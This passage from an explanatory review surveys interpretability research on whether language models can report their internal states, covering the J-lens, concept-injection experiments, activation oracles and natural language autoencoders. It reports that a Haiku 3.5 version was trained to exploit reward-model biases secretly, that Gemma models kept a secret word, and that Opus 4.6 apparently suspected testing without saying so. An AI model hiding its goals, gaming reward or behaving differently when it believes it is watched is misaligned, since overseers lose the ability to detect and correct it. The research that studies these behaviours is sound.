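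This result bears on whether reportable concepts guide behaviour, because if a model's statements had nothing to do with its decisions, it could have learned to write good reflections and still deceived people. But other explanations also predict the improvement. For example, practice at writing about honesty might make a model more honest in general, wherever it stores the relevant concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. He liked the experiment but thought that various theories could have motivated it, so it gave little support to this particular one.

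He also warns, about a different experiment in the study, that ablating a word's vector may just stop the model from writing the word. That could matter here too, since the model can't write an honest progress report without saying that the bug was invented. The spider experiment avoids this problem because the answer includes neither "spider" nor "ant".

### An approximate lens

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and it may miss a concept with no short name. The researchers built a version for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activations just before each word. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. This version sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

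A reading is also just a list, so it might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense to anyone. The noise before layer 38 could mean that early layers hold nothing reportable, or that the lens can't read them. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. He would use it to suggest hypotheses about a model, not to confirm them.

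Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia independently reproduced the core findings on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens made from only 25 prompts. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less sure of its details. On some questions, swapping the answer in Qwen worked about as well as swapping the unspoken concept. This weakens the argument from depth for those questions, because "France" and "Paris" might both be parts of one general representation of Frenchness. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code, so others can run the same tests on open models.

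### Comparison with the human brain

The study takes its title from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems, including those that produce speech.

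In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark discovery. The similarities they see between it and the brain's workspace include limited capacity, use in many tasks and a division between deliberate and automatic processing. They also proposed tests from human psychology. In one that Anthropic adapted, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" in the earlier part of the middle layers left the model able to name France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one.

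They also see important differences. Brain activity keeps circulating, while a language model passes each token through its layers once and can continue a thought only through the text it writes and its stored activations. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Their commentary isn't entirely independent, because it grew out of an exchange with the Anthropic team and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft.

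In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that models have a privileged set of representations but are less sure that these form a single workspace. The vectors might have little in common except that they affect future words, which is what the lens detects.

The study makes a claim about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. A state can be available for report and reasoning whether or not it feels like anything to be in it. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace, whereas Butlin and his colleagues remain very uncertain. Suppressing part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of imaginary people's experiences, so the change isn't evidence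 that Claude has experiences of its own.

### When a model's account has nothing to draw on

Most of what a model represents seems to lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features aligned with it, excluding features that just prompt the next word. Many of the others track details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range. If such a feature affects an answer but never enters the J-space, the model may have no access to it when explaining that answer. It could still give an explanation, but would have to rely on the text or on general knowledge, as an observer would.

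The two paths that Claude Haiku 3.5 used to add 36 and 59 could be a case of this. Dehaene and Naccache link the model's mistaken account of its addition to limited access to the J-space, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens did show the result of each step, with "21", "42" and "49" reaching the top of the readings in that order. But it did not show the method the model used for each step. A model might therefore report truthfully that it got 21 on the way to 49 and still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17.

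A model may be able to report a concept that doesn't appear in the readings. The lens may have missed the concept, or it may enter the J-space once somebody asks about it, as the line lengths did. A concept can also appear in the readings without the model reporting it. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings, but the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

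## Whether models can detect and name their own internal states

A language model will nearly always answer a question about what it is thinking, but researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether it depends on the model's internal state. They can test this by putting a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model what it notices. Several teams did so in 2025 and 2026 and found that models sometimes detect the concept. The teams disagree about whether this counts as introspection, partly because they define the word differently.

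### Weaker and stronger definitions

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Suppose a model rereads its own erratic text and correctly concludes that its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, is high. This counts as introspection under that definition because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report, but anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) therefore requires a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In its experiments, models reasoning about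 their own temperature could seem to meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition while failing this stricter one.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the model's report must depend on something that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal representation was altered".

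A simple rule can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\lVert h \rVert > \tau$$

If the length is normally 100 and $\tau$ is 110, adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to the activation raises the length to $\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$, and the warning appears. The warning is true, the internal change caused it, and nobody could have predicted it from the text. But the program, like a smoke alarm, doesn't represent its own states. Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate reports alone can't establish second-order computation, and that researchers also need evidence about how the model produces the reports.

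It can be hard to show even that a model has privileged access to its internal states. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a probe could predict one kind of label at least as well as the model did, using only the vectors for the input words before any layer had processed them. When they replaced another kind of label with labels based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

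### Concept injection in Claude

Concept injection avoids this problem because it changes the activations while keeping the text the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes a vector for "bread" by taking a Claude model's activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. The J-space experiments used the same kind of subtraction.

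He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added a multiple of the vector at one layer while the model read the question and answered. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

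Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released Claude model in the tests claimed to detect one.

Steering a model with a vector for bread tends to make it talk about bread, so it is not surprising that the model named bread. The early "yes" is more interesting because the vector has no obvious connection with having received an injection. Lindsey checked whether the vectors made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, and found no such increase on unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". He also checked whether the model was claiming a detection only because this let it mention bread. When he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

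Most trials failed. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections could make the model lose track of the question. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Intended and unintended outputs

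Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier internal states when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

He then repeated the test, injecting the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 now accepted the word as intentional much more often, and made up reasons for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect.

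The text was the same each time, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This is good evidence of privileged access but weaker evidence of second-order computation, because the model may, as Lindsey suggests, compare the word with what it had been about to predict. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than in the first experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

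### How much depends on the prompt

A model may register an injected concept and still answer "no" when asked about it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through the stored activations of earlier tokens. The probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one.

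The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Inside the model, the probability approached 100% near layer 60 of 64 before falling in the last few layers.

Other results count against the idea that the document taught the model how to introspect. With the document, the model's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without injections, was 70%. It was 84% when the researchers kept the document but falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights. It was also 84% when they replaced the document with filler text and asked vaguely whether a concept seemed salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

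Training may also discourage models from reporting injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ablated a direction associated with refusing requests in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding a single trained vector to the model's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. A low detection rate may therefore underestimate what a model can detect.

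### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of answers at any layer, and Llama in at most 13%.

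The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong guesses tended to be words for common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and name the right concept only when steering pushes them towards the word.

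Other results support this. Qwen detected injections about as often when the researchers stopped injecting before it began its answer, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer on average, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma uses largely separate mechanisms to detect an injection and to identify the injected concept.

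Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it chose "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time when those concepts were injected, but it never correctly chose "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to identify it every time. However, the researchers read these choices from layer 62, not from the model's final output.

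Choosing from a list is also easier than naming a concept unaided. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could make the right option more likely without the model recognising the injection. Stopping the injection before the question does not rule this out, because its effects remain in the stored activations. The two studies agree that information about the concept survives, but differ on whether the model accesses it by introspection.

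The absence of false alarms makes detection look more clear-cut than it is. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that Qwen introspects, because at the better layers it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of the false claims.

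### The gaslight control

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate these claims, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They did not alter the activations in these trials, but began the prompt with a long list of statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Sushi is life".

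Gemma 3 27B, when it could answer only "injection" or "no injection", called 48.5% of the gaslight trials injections but only 10.9% of the real injections. With a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers in one version of the test:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
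| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model usually noticed a real injection but was about as likely to attribute what it noticed to the prompt as to an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may be detecting anything unusual, not changes to their activations in particular. The table only partly supports this conclusion, since the model answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for gaslight prompts. It did worse with another version of the prompt, mostly answering "injection" regardless of what the researchers had done.

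A model that confuses the two sources may still be monitoring its states. A person can know that she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio that morning or it came to her unprompted. Singh and colleagues accept this point, and add that a model could pass their test through a simple mechanism that recognises typical signs of an injection. The control therefore counts against the claim that models detect injections as such, but it doesn't test for second-order computation.

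Lindsey found some evidence that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from text. He injected an unrelated word while a model read a sentence. In separate trials, Opus 4.1 could often copy the sentence exactly and name the injected word when he asked what it was thinking about. Nobody has run the gaslight control on that model, because Singh and colleagues did not have access to its activations. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) sets a similar test for models that accept images. To pass, a model has to report an injection and name the concept without listing it as something it saw.

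### Is it more than a threshold?

A model that detects injections without identifying them, and confuses them with odd prompts, behaves somewhat like the threshold rule. Macar and colleagues found a more complicated mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features promote the answer "No". A very large number of other features, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to injections in certain directions and suppress the gates. When they set the top gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

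For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected an injection of the difference between the two concepts, $v_A - v_B$, and also an injection of its exact opposite, $v_B - v_A$. A single direction that means "yes" therefore can't explain which injections the model detected, since two opposite vectors can't both push the model toward "yes" along that direction. The length of the concept vector didn't explain it either.

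This rules out the simplest version of the threshold rule but not every first-order mechanism. For example, a building can have thousands of smoke detectors wired to one alarm without representing anything about itself. Macar and colleagues cite a more favourable argument by Morris and Plunkett, who worry that an injection could cause a correct report that doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett think detection is the best available evidence against this, because the concept of bread has no direct connection with the concept of having received an injection.

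In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly does count as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change, does not rely on the model's own output, and does more than translate the change directly into words. This is reasonable on the weaker definitions, but Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model represents the change as a change in its own state.

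Zou and colleagues had three models say which of ten tokens had received an injection, or answer "none". The models found the right token 44 to 66% of the time, averaged over several sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates overstate how well the models do in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms were also common in some versions of the test. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

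The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" affected which position it reported. The researchers copied gate-head outputs from an injection at one token and router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' token 38 to 40% of the time and the gate heads' token 3 to 5%.

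Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention mattered very little. The difference may come from the tasks. To locate an injection, a model has to carry information from the affected token to the place where it answers, which is what attention heads do. It may not need to carry that information if it only has to answer "yes" or "no" while the injection continues.

### Finding the altered sentence

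The studies also conflict over when the ability develops. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma's base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints, detected injections reliably only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The base models Lindsey tested also failed to detect injections reliably.

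But in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of OLMo 3 32B was 89.6% accurate at identifying which of nine sentences they had altered, compared with 11.1% for guessing. They told the model in the question that there had been an injection, so it never had to decide whether one had happened. A model may already have the information about the injection before it learns from pairs of answers, and that training may teach it when to answer "no".

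Rubin and colleagues measured that information with a linear probe. Early in training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. An injection therefore leaves traces that even an untrained network carries forward. The task may require much less than a general ability to inspect one's own computation, though the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same traces.

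The strength of the injection also matters. Rubin and colleagues got their best results by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer. The same relative strength at a later layer gave an accuracy of 37.7%. Half of Rubin and colleagues' injections used random directions, whereas Zou and colleagues found that random directions of the same length as their concept vectors left accuracy below chance. A detection rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

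### Predicting one's own answers

In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested introspection without changing any activations. They trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on the same facts about it. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, it predicted its new behaviour better than its old, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour. The models struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks.

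A model could do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access, but the model would not need a representation of its own states. Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling.

He also reports an objection from Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, who argued in 2025 that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model's advantage in predicting itself could therefore arise because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. They found no advantage beyond this effect of similarity.

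*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models predicted it, without special training. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were.

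This may not be knowledge of the model's own future decisions, even though it looks like it. In a smaller model, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma, and they suggest that this led to a more careful analysis. The prediction may be better because of that analysis rather than because the model consulted anything about itself. Naphade and colleagues also trained a model to begin its answers with arbitrary words, and it learned to say what its first word would be without any training on that question. Some self-prediction may rely on associations of this kind.

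### Naming a concept and explaining it

When Claude correctly names an injected concept, a word in its answer depends on an internal state that nobody could have inferred from the prompt. This dependence is useful for explanation, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that a model names an injected concept mainly through its J-space component.

But a model that names an injected concept hasn't explained why it gave a particular answer, or when it would have answered differently. The researchers also choose the injected concept, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell which of its own concepts led to an ordinary answer. When Lindsey tricked Claude into accepting "bread" as its intended word, Claude had an internal state for bread and could say the word, but it made up its reason for thinking of bread. He warns that other details in the successful reports, such as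 a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be made up too.

The way researchers make the vectors also limits what a correct answer can show. They turn a word into a vector, inject it, and check whether the model returns the word. If a model's direction for "snow" also responded to white sand, the model would still answer "snow" and pass, so the experiment can't distinguish this direction from one that responds only to snow. It also can't test categories that have no name, because it starts from a word. A stricter test would have the model predict which new texts activate the direction, then compare those predictions with its activations.

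## Training models to describe internal states in words

Without specific training, language models are bad at describing what their internal directions encode, so several teams have trained models to do it. Most insert an activation into a model's input, as though it were a word, and train the model to describe what the activation encodes.

The model that writes the description is often separate from the target model, the one that produced the activation. Such a model could describe the target model accurately even if the target model couldn't describe itself.

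### Moving an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed the idea in *Patchscopes* (2024), where they copied an activation from one prompt into another and let the model continue. Suppose a model has read "the animal that spins webs". A researcher could copy the activation at "webs" into a second prompt that asks for the name of an animal, replacing the activation at a placeholder word. If the model then writes "spider", the activation probably encoded that concept, because nothing else in the second prompt suggests spiders.

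This basic version needs no training. The target model usually writes the description itself, in a separate run, but the description can depend heavily on the wording of the second prompt.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

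$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about what instructions the target model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. Others were questions about which words came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The harder tests involved information that was not in the text. Other researchers had trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle not trained on these versions' activations identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than simply having the model continue a message beginning "The secret is", which requires no access to activations.

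In these tests, the oracle translates the secret-keeping model's activations into words, and the secret-keeping model writes none of the answers. The two models have much in common because both started as copies of the same original. The oracle's answers are often wrong, and there is little in them to show when it is guessing. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught open models facts about 100 invented people. The models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about those people, but the oracles recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations for a person's name.

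### Reading the activation or recovering the text

An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about what the target model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and give an answer that anyone could have worked out from the text alone.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to read activations was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary version that saw only the text. For Ministral 8B, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% from activations.

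In another experiment, the model writing the descriptions had knowledge that the target model lacked, and its answers often reflected that knowledge instead of what the target model represented. The secret-word test avoids both problems because neither the text nor the oracle's training contained the secret.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which researchers can't supply for most of what an activation might encode. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder learns by rebuilding activations, but it uses English text instead of a list of features. It works as follows:

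1. Take an activation $h$ from one layer of the target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give $h$ to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, in place of one word in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from. It produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation.
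4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from an activation to $\bar{h}$ and 0.15 from an activation to its reconstruction, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

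This measure doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training included a penalty for moving too far from that starting point, and raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign of a private code.

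### What the descriptions revealed

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they steered the model along the difference between the two results, it ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

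As with the injected "bread", steering may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with this edit made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

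The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. More than 5% of responses were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated the suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were also counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The model's suspicion can't be observed directly, so these results show only that the measure moves in the expected direction.

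The descriptions have also led to findings that researchers could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

In another test, an AI agent had to find why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a made-up study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases secretly. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data. But the autoencoder's verbaliser had started as a copy of the same altered model, so it also had some knowledge of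 the made-up study and may have relied partly on that instead of the activation.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", but the words come from the verbaliser, not from Claude. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model lost little accuracy when used on lightly retrained versions of that model.

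### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The tiny wolf classifier's activation contains one number for snow and one for the muzzle. For a wolf in snow, the activation is (3, 2). A verbaliser could write, "There is snow and a wolf's muzzle, and the muzzle decides the label." A reconstructor could recover (3, 2) exactly from this description, so the FVE would be perfect. But the claim that the muzzle decides the label would be false, because the classifier gives the muzzle a weight of zero.

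Šekrst and Geld make this argument in general terms. One part of a description may identify an activation while another explains its role. Reconstruction rewards any wording that helps locate the activation, whether or not the explanation is right. Checking the explanation still requires an intervention, such as ablation or steering.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text, such as naming a king who does not appear in it, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their general themes and checking important findings by other methods. They trust claims more when they recur across several tokens.

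Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that better reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All their measures improved at first. Later, the descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, although reconstruction was still improving.

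The descriptions contained information that the model could not easily report. Qwen was usually better at judging a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser may have inferred some of this information, since it is a complete language model. Bazzani and Mossing improved the accuracy of the descriptions' claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

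The method is weakest on what-if questions. In one test, Qwen answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading mark next to one option, and a judge used the descriptions to decide whether Qwen would have answered differently without the mark. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which adding natural language autoencoders and similar tools to a plain transcript did not improve predictions of whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. An explanation should answer this kind of question, so the descriptions are better evidence of what a model represents than of why it gave an answer.

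### Training a copy to explain the original

Belinda Li and colleagues trained models on what-if questions directly. They kept a target model fixed and trained a second model, the explainer, on the results of experiments on the target. There were three tasks:

- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a direction from the target model and describes the inputs that activate it.
- **Predicting interventions.** It predicts how the target's output would change if researchers replaced part of its activations, for example with activations from a sentence about Rome instead of Paris.
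- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** It predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint.

For the first task, another model used each description to predict where the direction would be active in a text, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. This is close to the stricter test that concept injection lacks. For sparse autoencoder features, predictions from the descriptions correlated slightly better with the real activations (0.45) than predictions from the reference labels used in training (0.43).

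The explainers below all described Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column shows how well the descriptions of autoencoder features matched the reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted the real values:

| Explainer | Match with labels | Correlation for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
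| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.39 |

A copy of the target did much better than Qwen or the larger Llama, especially on whole activations. On the other two tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact effects of interventions 64% of the time and the effects of hints 83%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% and 58%. Without training, Qwen scored 5% and 9%, so whatever access it has to its own workings does not automatically lead to good explanations.

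The explainer is a trained copy of the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explainer's outputs.

### Is the advantage introspection?

Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage "follows from the architecture". A model is built to process its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. A model would therefore describe itself better than another model could, even without a special process for monitoring its own states.

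The table supports this reply. Llama 3 8B is an older model than the target, but it described the target just as well, presumably because the two have similar activations. Aligning the larger Llama's activations with the target's beforehand removed much of its disadvantage. The results depended on how similar the models were, as in Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection about self-prediction.

The reply explains the hint task less well, because there the explainer receives only text and has no activation from another model to translate. A copy of Qwen might instead work out what Qwen would answer without the hint and report that. Like predicting the second character of an answer, this would be privileged access but not introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense.

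The two sides therefore agree more than it seems. Li and colleagues claim that models can learn to explain themselves better than most other models can explain them, and their results support this. Their claim does not depend on the stronger one that the models introspect in Singh and colleagues' sense. The size of this advantage matters more to someone who wants accurate explanations than whether it counts as introspection.

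### Do explanations keep up with the model?

A model trained to explain an earlier version of itself might keep describing that version after its own behaviour has changed. Guo and colleagues, whose hint experiments showed that explanations and answers can share internal causes, tested whether this happens by training models on a fixed set of explanations.

Suppose that before training, a model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training example states that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B in both cases. If it has only memorised the training examples, it will still report that removing the hint changes its answer, whereas if its explanation follows its current behaviour, it will report no change.

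The researchers minimised two quantities together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(e \mid q) + \lambda\, D(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

The first term trains the model to give the fixed explanation $e$ in response to the question $q$. In the second term, $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities for ordinary answers, $p$, have moved from the original model's, $p_0$. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages such changes.

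When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the explanations given fitted the new behaviour better in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the second term, they fitted the old behaviour better.

The training explanations didn't have to be about the model's own answers. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama's answers, which matched explanations of Qwen's answers only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, but they were 69% accurate, compared with 88% after training on explanations of Qwen's answers.

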